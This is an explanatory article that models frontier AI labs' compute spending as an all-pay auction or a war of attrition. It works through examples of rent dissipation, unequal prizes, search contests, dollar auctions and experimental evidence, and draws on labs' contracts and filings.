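# Frontier AI compute spending as an all-pay auction or a war of attrition

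## What frontier labs spend, and what the two models assume

Frontier AI compute spending is what companies spend on chips, data centres and electricity to build and run the most capable AI models. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the current best level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Four large cloud companies (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) build most of the computing capacity, though Meta mostly uses its own. Their capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the four companies' guidance at the end of October and got $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026.

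Some of this spending meets customer demand, and some comes from fear that a rival will get ahead. Contest theory, the part of economics that studies rivals who use up resources to win something, has two standard models that fit this fear. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays what they bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. In a war of attrition, each side pays for as long as it stays in, and the last one left takes the prize. Losers pay in both, unlike in an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays. Economists use the models to work out how much of the spending is wasted and when a losing company gives up. Researchers who later studied AI races also asked whether rivals skimp on safety.

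### What a frontier lab buys

A lab's main purchase is computing capacity, or "compute". Labs use it for research, training, and inference, which means running a finished model for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference. Press reports describe the cost of compute in three ways, each measuring something different.

One kind of compute spending is the cost of building data centres: land, power supply, cooling and chips. The builder pays up front and owns the data centre. Google and Meta build on a huge scale and share the capacity between their frontier labs and their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that OpenAI had no debt and almost no capex of its own.

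Such labs rent computing capacity under contracts that run for years. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that it pays only as the suppliers deliver. Its equipment leases with the chip designer Broadcom last five years, while some of its power and data-centre arrangements have initial terms of 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). A contract total is therefore a commitment to future payments, and adding it to the capex of the cloud company that builds the capacity counts the same data centre twice.

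The cost of a training run is the smallest of the three. It covers the compute that goes into one model, so it is already included in the cost of building or renting. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the final runs of released models with everything the developer spent on research compute. The runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, but final runs were a minority of the spending at all three. In a contest model, a lab's bid is therefore its whole research effort, and the published cost of a training run understates it several times over.

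### Who pays whom

Customers and investors pay the labs, the labs pay cloud companies, and the cloud companies pay chip makers, builders and power suppliers. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, a cloud company outside the big four, is an example. On 23 November 2026 Oracle announced that it had raised all the money it needed to fulfil the contract. It said that its campus at Abilene, where OpenAI trained a recent model, was nearly complete, and that it expected the handover of racks of Nvidia chips at the next campus within weeks. Oracle raises the capital and is responsible for the buildings, and the project is worth financing because OpenAI has promised to pay. Amazon and Google also design their own chips, Trainium and the TPU, and Anthropic rents both.

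The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, has warned about circular financing, in which cloud companies take equity stakes in labs and the labs commit to years of purchases from the same companies. It complained that the terms of such deals "are typically poorly disclosed" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's share prospectus: Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the company, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first.

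Cloud companies own stakes in some of the labs, which makes it hard to identify the contestants. The BIS places OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier of model development but notes that they have little outside business in compute and cloud services. A model with labs as the bidders treats cloud companies only as sellers of compute. A model with cloud companies as the bidders has to account for Microsoft, for example, gaining when a lab it partly owns beats Microsoft's own products. Neither the textbook all-pay auction nor the textbook war of attrition includes cross-shareholdings.

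### What a loser can recover

A cost is sunk if the payer cannot get it back after losing. Both contest models assume that the whole bid is sunk, and the three kinds of spending all come close to that, some more than others.

A lab cannot recover compute it has already used for experiments. It keeps what it learned, but its rivals also gain some of that knowledge because they can copy methods that work and skip those that failed.

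The owner of a data centre, by contrast, can rent it to another company. In May 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic, a direct competitor, the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had used for its own models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes that deal and estimates that the five best-equipped labs together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. There are therefore many other possible tenants. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which favoured owners, but those conditions might not last. The BIS expects that if the large cloud companies cut back, chip makers, contractors, labs and lenders would all lose revenue at the same time. A lab that dropped out then would be competing with other companies for tenants, which would make it harder to recover its spending.

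Contracts fall in between, depending on their cancellation terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes about two thirds of Anthropic's contract value as non-cancelable and about a third as partly cancelable. Anthropic can leave even the non-cancelable deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are not public. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX for the Colossus capacity is among the easiest to leave. It runs to May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.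 Anthropic's income could therefore fall much faster than its obligations.

The theory's predictions depend on whether a firm keeps paying after it drops out. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (1999) analyses N + K firms competing for N prizes, so K of them must eventually drop out. If a firm keeps paying its full costs after it quits, when it quits depends on neither K nor what the other firms do. If quitting ends the payments, the firms that value a prize least drop out at once, leaving N + 1. A lab with 20-year obligations that it must honour regardless of use is closer to the first case, while a lab whose contract can be ended on 90 days' notice is closer to the second.

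### The vocabulary of contests

The prize is the extra profit a lab expects from winning the race rather than losing it. A lab that would earn 120 in first place and 20 in second is competing for a prize of 100, regardless of the size of the total AI market.

A contest success function is a formula that turns each contestant's effort into a chance of winning. In the usual version, for two labs that spend x₁ and x₂, the first lab wins with probability

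x₁^γ / (x₁^γ + x₂^γ)

where γ (gamma) measures how decisive spending is. If the labs spend 60 and 40, the bigger spender wins 60% of the time when γ is 1, 69% when γ is 2 and 98% when γ is 10. As γ grows without limit, the bigger spender wins for certain. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, point out that the all-pay auction is exactly this limit.

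A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each contestant, in which no contestant can gain by changing only its own. If γ = 1, the prize is 100 and both labs spend 25, each wins half the time and nets 25 on average. If one lab alone changes its spending to 30 or 20, it nets about 24.5 on average, so spending 25 each is an equilibrium.

Rent dissipation is the contestants' combined spending as a share of the prize's value. In the example, the labs together spend 50 competing for a prize worth 100, so dissipation is 50%.

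A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, such as a footballer randomly sending half of all penalties to the left. In an all-pay auction, if a company knows its rival will bid 25, its best reply is to bid slightly more. The rival would then want to bid higher still, and so on until one of them does better to bid nothing, which gives the other a reason to cut its bid. No pair of fixed bids is stable, and Baye and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists only in mixed strategies. The randomness is usually taken to represent each company's uncertainty about what the other will do, rather than boards literally setting budgets at random.

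### The rules side by side

| | All-pay auction | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Each contestant chooses | an amount to spend, without seeing the rivals' amounts | how long to go on paying |
| The prize goes to | the highest spender | the last to quit |
| A loser pays | its whole bid | its costs up to the moment it quits |
| The winner pays | its whole bid | its costs up to the moment the last rival quits |

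The main difference between the models is in the last row. Let v be the value of the prize to a lab, x the most it is prepared to spend, and y the most its single rival is prepared to spend. If x is larger than y, the lab wins and ends up with v − x in the all-pay auction. In the war of attrition it ends up with v − y, because it can stop spending once the rival quits. If x is smaller than y, the lab loses x in both models. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the limits are 80 and 50. In the all-pay auction, the two labs spend 130 in total and the winner is left with 20. In the war of attrition, they spend 100 and the winner is left with 50. Because the winner pays only the loser's limit, Baye and colleagues call the war of attrition a second-price all-pay auction.

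Companies order a new generation of data centres before they see what their rivals' models can do, so these orders look like sealed bids in an all-pay auction. A lab that covers its losses quarter after quarter, hoping a competitor runs out of money, is fighting a war of attrition.

### Five assumptions to check

In their textbook forms the two models share a set of assumptions, any of which could fail for AI.

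1. There is one indivisible prize. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called a winner-take-all market unlikely, on the ground that most big investors will in effect hold shares in all the leading companies. That is an argument about who gets funding more than about who gets customers. If second place also pays well, theory offers less help: *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* describes contests with several unequal prizes as rather neglected, because they are much harder to solve.

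2. Whatever a contestant spends is lost if it loses. The Colossus lease is a clear exception, and used research compute is a clear case in favour.

3. The highest or longest spender wins. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, yet by June 2026 Axios had Anthropic in the lead. One reversal does not show that spending is unimportant, but it fits a contest success function with a moderate γ better than it fits an auction.

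4. Each contestant knows what winning is worth to the others. The value in the formula also covers skill, since a lab that needs half as much compute for the same progress behaves like one that values the prize twice as highly. Rivals would have to know that too. Some models relax the assumption; in *The Generalized War of Attrition* each firm's value is private.

5. The set of rivals is fixed. Labs can enter, merge or leave, and SpaceX now competes with Anthropic and Google while it rents capacity to both.

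### Two other explanations

High spending could also be ordinary investment to meet demand, which is the simplest alternative to a contest. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". A company selling shares has reason to stress demand, but the rise in chip rents supports the claim. If this explanation is right, a company's spending should follow its expected revenue, and a rival's budget should matter only if it might draw customers away.

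The other alternative is a preemption race, in which the advantage goes to whoever moves first. When a company commits matters more than how much it spends in total or how long it can keep going, and a latecomer may lose without having spent much. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, makes this case with a thought experiment. Even if sure of the technology, the owner of the world's only AI company would build slowly, wait for some revenue and see how the cooling systems performed. Real companies hurry because land, power and labour are scarce and competitors will take them. The essay treats this rush as one part of an arms race in which each cloud company escalates to match the others, so it mixes preemption with something closer to an all-pay auction.

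The order of Anthropic's purchases fits preemption fairly well. Its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). It commits first to sites and power, which a rival could take, and later to chips, which improve every year. But buildings also take longer to finish than chips take to install, so a company with no rivals might well buy in the same order.

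## An all-pay auction between labs, worked through

If fear of a rival explains part of the labs' spending, we can use the all-pay auction to calculate how much, given only what winning is worth to each lab. Nobody knows those values for AI, so the amounts below are illustrative, in billions of dollars.

### Two labs with equal prizes

Suppose each of two labs would earn 1,000 more by winning than by losing. No pair of fixed bids is stable, because one lab could always do better by raising or cutting its bid.

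Each lab therefore has to be unpredictable, and the equilibrium determines exactly how. Let F(x) be the chance that the rival bids less than x. A lab that bids x wins with that chance and pays x either way, so its average profit is

1,000 × F(x) − x

A lab chooses at random only among equally profitable bids, since otherwise it would always make the most profitable one. Its expected profit, 1,000F(x) − x, must therefore be the same for every bid x it might make. A bid of zero costs nothing and wins nothing, so that profit is zero and F(x) = x/1,000, which means each lab is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 1,000. A bid of 250 wins 25% of the time and a bid of 900 wins 90%, and both break even on average.

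The range of bids has to run from 0 to 1,000. If neither lab ever bid more than 800, one of them could bid 801, always win and keep 199. If neither ever bid less than 100, a bid of 100 would always lose, and the lab would save money by bidding nothing.

The average bid is 500, so the two labs together spend 1,000 on average, which is the whole prize, and their average profit is zero. The higher bid averages 667 and the lower 333, so on average the winner gains 333 and the loser loses 333. In half of all contests, the labs together spend more than the prize is worth, so combined spending above any plausible prize doesn't prove that the companies are irrational.

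Full dissipation means the labs gain nothing on balance. Society may still gain, because the research can help customers and other companies, and the chips keep working.

### Two labs with unequal prizes

Now suppose winning is worth 1,000 to one lab and only 600 to the other, perhaps because the first has more products that would benefit from a better model. The weaker lab never bids more than 600. The stronger lab can therefore win for certain by bidding just over 600, which leaves it with 400, and every bid it makes in equilibrium has to be worth that much. If G(x) is the chance that the weaker lab bids x or less, then

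1,000 × G(x) − x = 400

and so G(x) = (400 + x)/1,000. At x = 0 this is 40%, which means that the weaker lab stays out 40% of the time. Otherwise it is equally likely to bid any amount up to 600. The stronger lab always bids, and it too is equally likely to choose any amount up to 600, because the weaker lab must break even on every bid it makes.

The stronger lab spends 300 on average. The weaker lab also averages 300 when it bids, but it bids only 60% of the time, so its overall average is 180. When both bid, each is equally likely to win, which gives the weaker lab a 30% chance of the prize. Its expected winnings are 30% of 600, or 180, equal to its average spending. The stronger lab wins 70% of the time, for expected winnings of 700. Subtracting its average spending of 300 leaves an expected profit of 400.

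Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, gives the general formulas. If the stronger lab's prize is v₁ and the weaker lab's smaller prize is v₂, the stronger lab spends v₂/2 on average and the weaker lab spends v₂²/(2v₁) on average. The table keeps the weaker lab's prize at 600 and varies the stronger lab's.

| Value of winning to the stronger lab | 600 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
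|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker lab stays out | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Weaker lab wins | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Stronger lab spends | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Weaker lab spends | 300 | 180 | 90 |
| Total spending | 600 | 480 | 390 |
| Stronger lab keeps | 0 | 400 | 1,400 |

The stronger lab's spending depends only on what winning is worth to its rival. If the prize doubles in value for the stronger lab, from 1,000 to 2,000, that lab still bids 300 on average, but the weaker lab stays out more often. In this model, the labs spend less in total on an uneven race than on an even one, and the whole reduction comes from the weaker lab.

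Kirkegaard found that this conclusion depends on each lab knowing exactly what winning is worth to the other. In a version with private prizes, each lab knows its own prize but only the range from which its rival's is drawn. If two labs start out equal and the top of one lab's range rises slightly, both spend more. This reversal holds however small the uncertainty is. The labs also keep some of the prize's value when prizes are private. If each prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, the labs together spend 333 on average, while the winner's prize averages 667. Real labs do not know one another's prizes, so we can't firmly tell from the auction model whether a small lead lowers or raises spending. When the lead is very large, the lab behind spends almost nothing in both versions.

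### More than two labs

Adding labs does not increase average total spending if winning is worth the same to all of them, but it makes behaviour harder to predict. Baye and colleagues proved that three or more equal labs have infinitely many equilibria. With three labs and a prize of 1,000, all three may follow the same plan and spend 333 each on average, or two may bid as in the two-lab case while the third never bids. In the equilibria between these, the third lab either stays out or bids above some minimum. If the minimum is 250, it stays out half the time and spends 292 on average, while the others spend 354 each. Total spending averages 1,000 in every case, and no lab expects a profit.

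When one strong lab faces several equal weaker ones, total spending can depend on how many of the weaker labs bid. Suppose the earlier example had a second weaker lab, also with a prize of 600. If only one of the weaker labs ever bids, average total spending is still 480. If both bid and use the same strategy, the stronger lab spends 260 on average and each weaker lab spends 102, so the total falls to 464. Baye and colleagues showed that spending is highest when only one challenger is active. The stronger lab keeps 400 on average in both cases.

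If the three labs have different prizes, there is only one equilibrium, and the third lab never bids in it, even if its prize is 599 and the second lab's is 600. This prediction fits AI badly, since five frontier labs are paying for large amounts of compute. Perhaps each believes it is one of the top two. A simpler explanation is that the highest spender does not always win.

### When luck matters

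The contest success function introduced earlier allows for luck. Economists call a contest that uses it a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, and in the standard case γ is 1, so a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Random bidding is then unnecessary. Suppose four equal labs compete for 1,000. If a lab spends x and the other three together spend Y, one more dollar raises its expected winnings by

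1,000 × Y / (x + Y)²

The lab keeps spending until this equals one dollar. With four identical labs, Y is 3x, and solving gives x = 187.5. Together they spend 750, or 75% of the prize, and each expects a profit of 62.5.

For N equal labs, the dissipated share is (N − 1)/N, so it rises from 50% with two labs to 80% with five. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) finds the same fraction for one kind of tournament in which candidates spend money to show how good they are. This result may be relevant to labs that train impressive models partly to convince investors.

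Weaker labs also keep competing when luck helps decide the winner. If the prize is worth 1,000 to the stronger lab and 600 to the weaker one, the stronger lab spends 234 and the weaker one 141 in the standard Tullock contest. The weaker lab always takes part, wins 37.5% of the time and has an expected profit of 84 after its spending. This is closer to the actual frontier than a model in which the third-placed lab never bids.

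Spending can reach the all-pay auction's level of full dissipation even if the lab that spends more sometimes loses. Kirkegaard cites a proof by José Alcalde and Matthias Dahm that for two contestants, any γ of 2 or more has an equilibrium with the same average spending as the all-pay auction. At γ = 2, a lab that outspends its rival 60 to 40 still loses 31% of the time.

### Searching for the best model

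In both models so far, a lab only chooses how much to spend. Research is more like a search, in which a lab tries one idea after another, keeps the best and decides when to stop. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses this case. Each try costs a fixed amount and gives a result of random quality. Contestants cannot see one another's results, and the best final result wins a fixed prize.

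If the number of tries is unlimited, the labs together spend the whole prize on average, even though none of them randomises its bid. Each lab stops at its first result above a fixed quality threshold, so its spending depends on luck in the research. A result exactly at the threshold would lose, because every rival's final result is above it, so accepting it is worth nothing. At the threshold a lab is indifferent between stopping and searching on, so searching on must also be worth nothing. If a try costs 10 and the prize is 1,000, each of two labs searches until it gets a result in the top 2%, which takes 50 tries and costs 500 on average. With four labs, each searches until it gets a result in the top 4%, which costs 250 on average. Average total spending is 1,000 in both cases.

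If each of the two labs can make at most 50 tries and can go back to its best earlier result, their combined spending falls from 1,000 to about 550, and they keep the rest as profit. This profit comes from contests in which at least one lab runs out of tries without reaching the threshold, so the other may win without close competition. The version with a limit seems closer to AI, because release dates and scarce compute both restrict how many experiments a lab can run before it has to ship a model. The earlier finding that final training runs use only a minority of research compute also fits with many tries and few winners.

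Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention AI labs as an example that fits only in part, because what a lab earns depends on how good its model is, and several labs can profit at once. They fixed the prize to isolate the effect of competition.

### A series of model generations

Labs also compete repeatedly. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two rivals who fight a sequence of battles, each decided partly by luck, with one prize for the overall winner. It proves that dissipation is never complete in a contest that a finite number of battles can settle.

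A best-of-three contest for a prize of 1,000, in which each battle is a standard Tullock contest, shows why. The two labs together spend 328 on the first battle. The loser must then win twice in a row, so it cuts back, which lets the leader cut back too, and they spend only 188 on the second battle. A quarter of the time, the lab that is behind wins the second battle, and they spend 500 on the third, which decides the contest. Total spending averages 641, which is more than the 500 they would spend on a single battle but well below the value of the prize.

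Economists call this the discouragement effect. Adding more battles does not remove it if an early win counts as much as a late one. Deng and colleagues showed that in a tug-of-war, where a lab must get a certain number of wins ahead to take the prize, total spending falls short of the prize by at least some fixed share, however large the required lead is. They also proved that spending comes arbitrarily close to the whole prize if every lead is almost certain to be reversed. Their example is a contest with many rounds, in which shocks such as a new technology can force the leader to defend its position. The leader has a large advantage in each round but will almost certainly lose one eventually, so the follower never gives up for good and the leader can never stop defending its position. They compare this to Nokia and Kodak, whose leads in feature phones and film did not survive smartphones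 and digital cameras.

Which version better describes AI depends on how much of a lead carries over from one generation of models to the next. If a better model brings in more users and money and helps its developer build the next one, the race is like a tug-of-war, and labs that are behind should cut their spending. If new methods spread quickly and each generation gives followers a fresh chance, the labs together spend nearly the full value of the prize competing for it. Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite having less compute, which supports the second version, though it is only one reversal.

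In both versions, the prize comes only at the end, whereas AI labs earn revenue from every generation of models. Competition in AI also has no agreed end point. Deng and colleagues note that neither side would spend anything if no finite series of wins could decide the contest, so their results apply only if the labs believe that someone will eventually win for good.

### Does an enormous prize justify any budget?

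In an all-pay auction between two equal labs, a larger prize raises bids but not expected profit. If the prize rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the labs raise their average bids from 500 to 5,000, and each still expects zero profit, the same as if it had stayed out. The model therefore supports only part of the common argument for heavy AI spending, which is that the winner will gain so much that no budget is too large.

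Budgets are the first limit. Suppose the prize is 10,000 and neither lab can raise more than 400. Both bid 400, each wins half the time, and each expects to gain 4,600. Fixed bids are stable now because neither lab can go higher and any lower bid would lose. Together they spend 8% of the prize, and spending would be the same if the prize were ten times larger. Observed spending would then be evidence of how much investors will provide, and would say little about the value of winning. (A legal cap on bids works in a similar way, as a later section explains.)

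Unequal budgets change the result. If one lab can raise 400 and the other only 300, the richer lab can guarantee a win by spending just over 300. In equilibrium the poorer lab stays out 97% of the time, and the two together spend about 300 instead of 800. A small fundraising advantage is worth far more than the money itself, so labs have a strong reason to compete for investors before they compete on models.

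Labs might also be wrong about the prize, and competition does not correct an error that they all share. If two labs believe that winning is worth 1,000 when it is really worth 400, together they spend an average of 1,000 and lose 600. If one lab then learns the true value while the other keeps bidding as before, each extra 10 it spends raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth only 4. It therefore drops out, leaving only the lab that overestimates the prize.

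Finally, the loser may also make a profit, in which case the labs compete only for the difference. If the winner would earn 10,000 and the loser 9,000, two labs compete for 1,000 and keep 9,000 each on average. Ozdenoren and Erkurt proved a version of this for any number of contestants, in which each ends up, on average, with exactly the last-place prize. If that prize is zero, rewards for second or third place don't raise the average profit. Four labs that share 1,000 as 500, 300, 200 and 0 spend the full 1,000 on average, just as they would if the winner took everything.

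The same logic applies to losses. Suppose AI threatens a company's existing business, and losing the race would cost it 200 while winning would bring in 800. The prize, which is the difference between winning and losing, is still 1,000, but the company now expects to end up 200 worse off whether it competes or stays out. It can rationally spend hundreds of billions on a race it would have paid to prevent. This is a better argument for heavy spending than an infinite prize, because it only requires that the company have a business worth defending.

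### The dollar auction

Labs can raise their bids after seeing what rivals have done, which bidders in a sealed-bid auction can't do. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes a party game with this feature. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Suppose the bids stand at $1 and 95 cents. The lower bidder can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the other person gives up. The other bidder then faces the same choice. According to Shubik, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), "a total of payments between three and five dollars is not uncommon". He recommended playing the game at a party when spirits are high, so this evidence is anecdotal, not experimental.

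Shubik thought that even rational players would escalate past the value of the prize. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) proved him wrong, using a version in which every bidder pays. The bidders together never pay more than a dollar on average in any equilibrium. With five-cent steps, two rivals can fight with an expected gain of zero each if the one behind raises 90% of the time. A raise costs 10 cents and gives a 10% chance that the other bidder will stop and concede the dollar, so it breaks even on average.

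Long fights can happen in this equilibrium. Once two rivals have started and the price stands at 10 cents, there is about a 15% chance that it reaches a dollar and about a 5% chance that their combined payments reach three dollars. In another equilibrium, the first person to bid gets the dollar for five cents because everyone else expects a challenge to lead to a fight that gains them nothing. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that escalation may come from bidders failing to settle on one of the cheaper equilibria. That could explain why fights start, but not why average payments exceed the value of the prize.

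A rational bidder ignores money already spent, in the dollar auction as in AI. A lab deciding whether to fund its next model should compare that model's cost with what it might gain. A race can therefore continue long after total spending has passed the value of the prize, even though each step looks sensible by itself. Earlier theorists avoided this result by assuming that all bidders have the same known budget. The bidders can then work backwards from that limit, see who will win and stop at once. AI labs have no such fixed limit, because a new investor can always increase their budgets.

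Companies have made money from similar auctions. In an online penny auction, customers pay a fee for each bid, each bid raises the price slightly, and the last bidder buys the item. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* covers more than 160,000 of them, run by one company over four years. In over 2,000 of these, the prize was cash, so bidders knew what it was worth. The company took in 204% of the cash's face value on average.

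### What people bid in experiments

Laboratory experiments test the sealed-bid model more directly. In *All-pay auctions* (2006), Gneezy and Smorodinsky had 120 economics students bid for 100 points in groups of 4, 8 or 12. Each group played ten rounds and saw all the bids after each one. Total bids exceeded 100 in 141 of the 150 rounds, whereas theory predicts that they should average 100 and exceed it in about half. Bids fell with experience, but in the last round they still totaled more than twice the value of the prize. Groups of 4 went from an average total of 250 in the first round to 205 in the last, and groups of 12 went from 490 to 240. Four students made a profit and 102 lost money.

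The winning bid was above 100 in only 8 rounds. The groups overpaid because too many people bid high and lost. As the theory predicted, about half of the students in groups of 8 bid close to zero in the last round, but the rest bid more aggressively than predicted. Gneezy and Smorodinsky also report an earlier experiment by Douglas Davis and Robert Reilly, in which four bidders together paid 470 cents for a prize of 200 cents.

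Overbidding in experiments depends on the number of bidders. Pairs do not reliably overbid, though they choose very low and very high bids more often than the theory predicts. The overbidding results are therefore more relevant to a race among five labs than to a race between two.

People also overspend when luck plays a part. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that average spending in 30 experiments with the standard Tullock contest was 72% above the prediction. If four labs overspent by the same proportion, they would spend a total of 1,290 on a prize of 1,000, instead of the predicted 750. Sheremeta lists possible reasons. Some people enjoy winning for its own sake, and will even spend money in a contest with no prize. Others make mistakes, act on impulse or care more about beating their rivals than about their own earnings.

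It is hard to know how far this applies to companies. The students played for small sums and had minutes to decide, while a lab has finance staff, a board and investors who can refuse to pay. A wish to beat rivals could easily persist despite these checks, especially in a company whose founder controls it. Laboratory contests between groups produce even more overspending than contests between individuals, but each group member decides how much to contribute, which is not how a company sets its budget.

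The theory predicts the direction of effects better than their size. Sheremeta found that total spending rises with the size of the prize, as predicted, and that weaker contestants cut back when they face a stronger one. The prediction that a lab far behind will spend less therefore has more experimental support than any figure for the labs' total spending.

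## A war of attrition between labs, worked through

In a war of attrition, unlike an all-pay auction, a lab decides every day whether to go on, knowing that its rival has not quit yet. The model comes from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed contests in which two animals display at each other without fighting until one gives up and the other takes the territory or the food. Both animals use up time and energy while displaying. A lab's cost is its burn, the money it spends each year to stay at the frontier and would save by quitting. The amounts below are again illustrative, in billions of dollars, and a dollar spent five years from now counts the same as a dollar spent today.

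### How long two equal labs hold out

Suppose two labs each spend 100 a year, and winning is worth 600 more to each than losing. No shared quitting date can be an equilibrium. If both labs planned to stop after two years, either could stay one day longer and win. If both planned to stop after four years, each would pay 400 for an even chance of winning 600, and would do better to quit at once.

As in the auction, each lab has to randomise, so staying and quitting must be equally good. A lab that stays one more month pays about 8.3, and it wins 600 if its rival quits during that month. The cost and the expected gain balance if the rival's chance of quitting that month is 8.3/600, or 1.4%. In general, a lab is indifferent when

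rival's quitting rate = lab's own cost per year / lab's own prize

The quitting rate is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a lab quits, given that it has not quit yet. In the example it is 100/600, or one sixth per year, for both labs.

The labs quit at a combined rate of one third a year, so the contest lasts three years on average. Together they spend 200 a year, so their average total spending is 600, equal to the whole prize. Neither lab expects a profit, just as in an all-pay auction between equals, but the winner gains 300 on average and the loser loses 300, compared with 200 each in an auction for the same prize. About 28% of contests end within a year. Another 14% last more than six years, by which time even the winner has spent more than the prize is worth.

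The quitting rate stays the same however long the contest has lasted. Two labs that have competed for five years will continue for another three years on average, so the time already spent is not evidence that the contest is about to end.

Maynard Smith argued that a bird that loses one territory settles in a worse one, so full dissipation wastes only the difference in value between the two. It doesn't require a population to use all the energy in its food fighting over that food, which no population could survive.

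Maynard Smith also concluded that a contestant should not reveal how long it intends to continue. If animals could settle contests by announcing their intentions, each would announce that it would go on forever. The model therefore predicts that winners and losers behave alike until near the end, and he cited observations of Siamese fighting fish that fit this prediction. By the same reasoning, a lab's public promise to outspend everyone is weak evidence of how long it will continue, unless the lab would lose a lot by breaking it.

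### When the lab with more to gain usually loses

Suppose winning is worth 1,000 to one lab and 600 to the other, and both still spend 100 a year. For both labs to be indifferent between staying and quitting, the weaker one must quit at a rate of 100/1,000, or 10% a year, and the stronger one at 100/600, or about 17% a year. Because the stronger lab quits faster, it loses 62.5% of the time. On average, the contest lasts 3.75 years and costs the two labs 750 in total. The stronger lab's average net gain is zero, whereas in the all-pay auction with these prizes it won 70% of the time and kept 400 on average.

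The calculation is correct, but it is hard to believe as a description of behaviour. The stronger lab has no reason of its own to quit faster. It does so in equilibrium only because the weaker lab would otherwise be unwilling to stay. In the lecture notes *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) calls a similar example strange and suggests that it may be more realistic for the weaker player to drop out immediately.

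### Equilibria without a fight

The model has equilibria in which one lab quits immediately. If a lab is sure that its rival will never quit, its best reply is to leave on the first day. The rival's plan to fight forever then costs the rival nothing, so neither lab wastes any money. Unfortunately, this also works with the roles reversed, so the lab with a prize of 1,000 might be the one that leaves.

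Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) proved in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* that there are also equilibria in between. In these, one lab quits at the start with some probability, and if it stays, both randomise as before. If one of the two equal labs competing for a prize of 600 quits at the start half the time, total spending averages 300 and its rival expects a profit of 300. Average waste can range from nothing to the whole prize, depending on the probability of quitting at the start, so the textbook model alone gives no firm prediction about waste.

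Animals may settle on one equilibrium by convention. Maynard Smith showed that the rule "the first to arrive stays and the latecomer leaves" is stable, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a long contest. The opposite rule is also stable. Either rule lets the animals avoid fighting altogether. But such conventions become established over many similar contests, and frontier AI has not had many.

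### Which lab gives up

Economists have tried to narrow down the equilibria by making the model more realistic, as Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole did in 1986. Myatt (2005) describes their model in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*. Two firms do not know each other's costs, and either might be profitable forever even with a competitor, in which case it never quits. A firm that threatens to fight forever therefore risks having to do so, and only one equilibrium remains.

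Levin's notes contain a simpler version in which the prizes are known but each player has a small chance of being a type that never quits. The longer a lab stays in, the more its rival suspects that it will never leave. Once a lab is certain of this, it has no reason to continue, so in equilibrium both labs must reach certainty on the same day. Suppose the prizes are again 1,000 and 600, and the chance of a never-quitting type is 1%. At the quitting rates calculated above, any ordinary stronger lab would be gone after 28 years, but an ordinary weaker lab might last 46. The two dates can match only if the weaker lab often quits at the start, which it does 84% of the time. If the chance of a never-quitting type is 0.1%, this rises to 94%. The stronger lab therefore usually wins, as one would expect.

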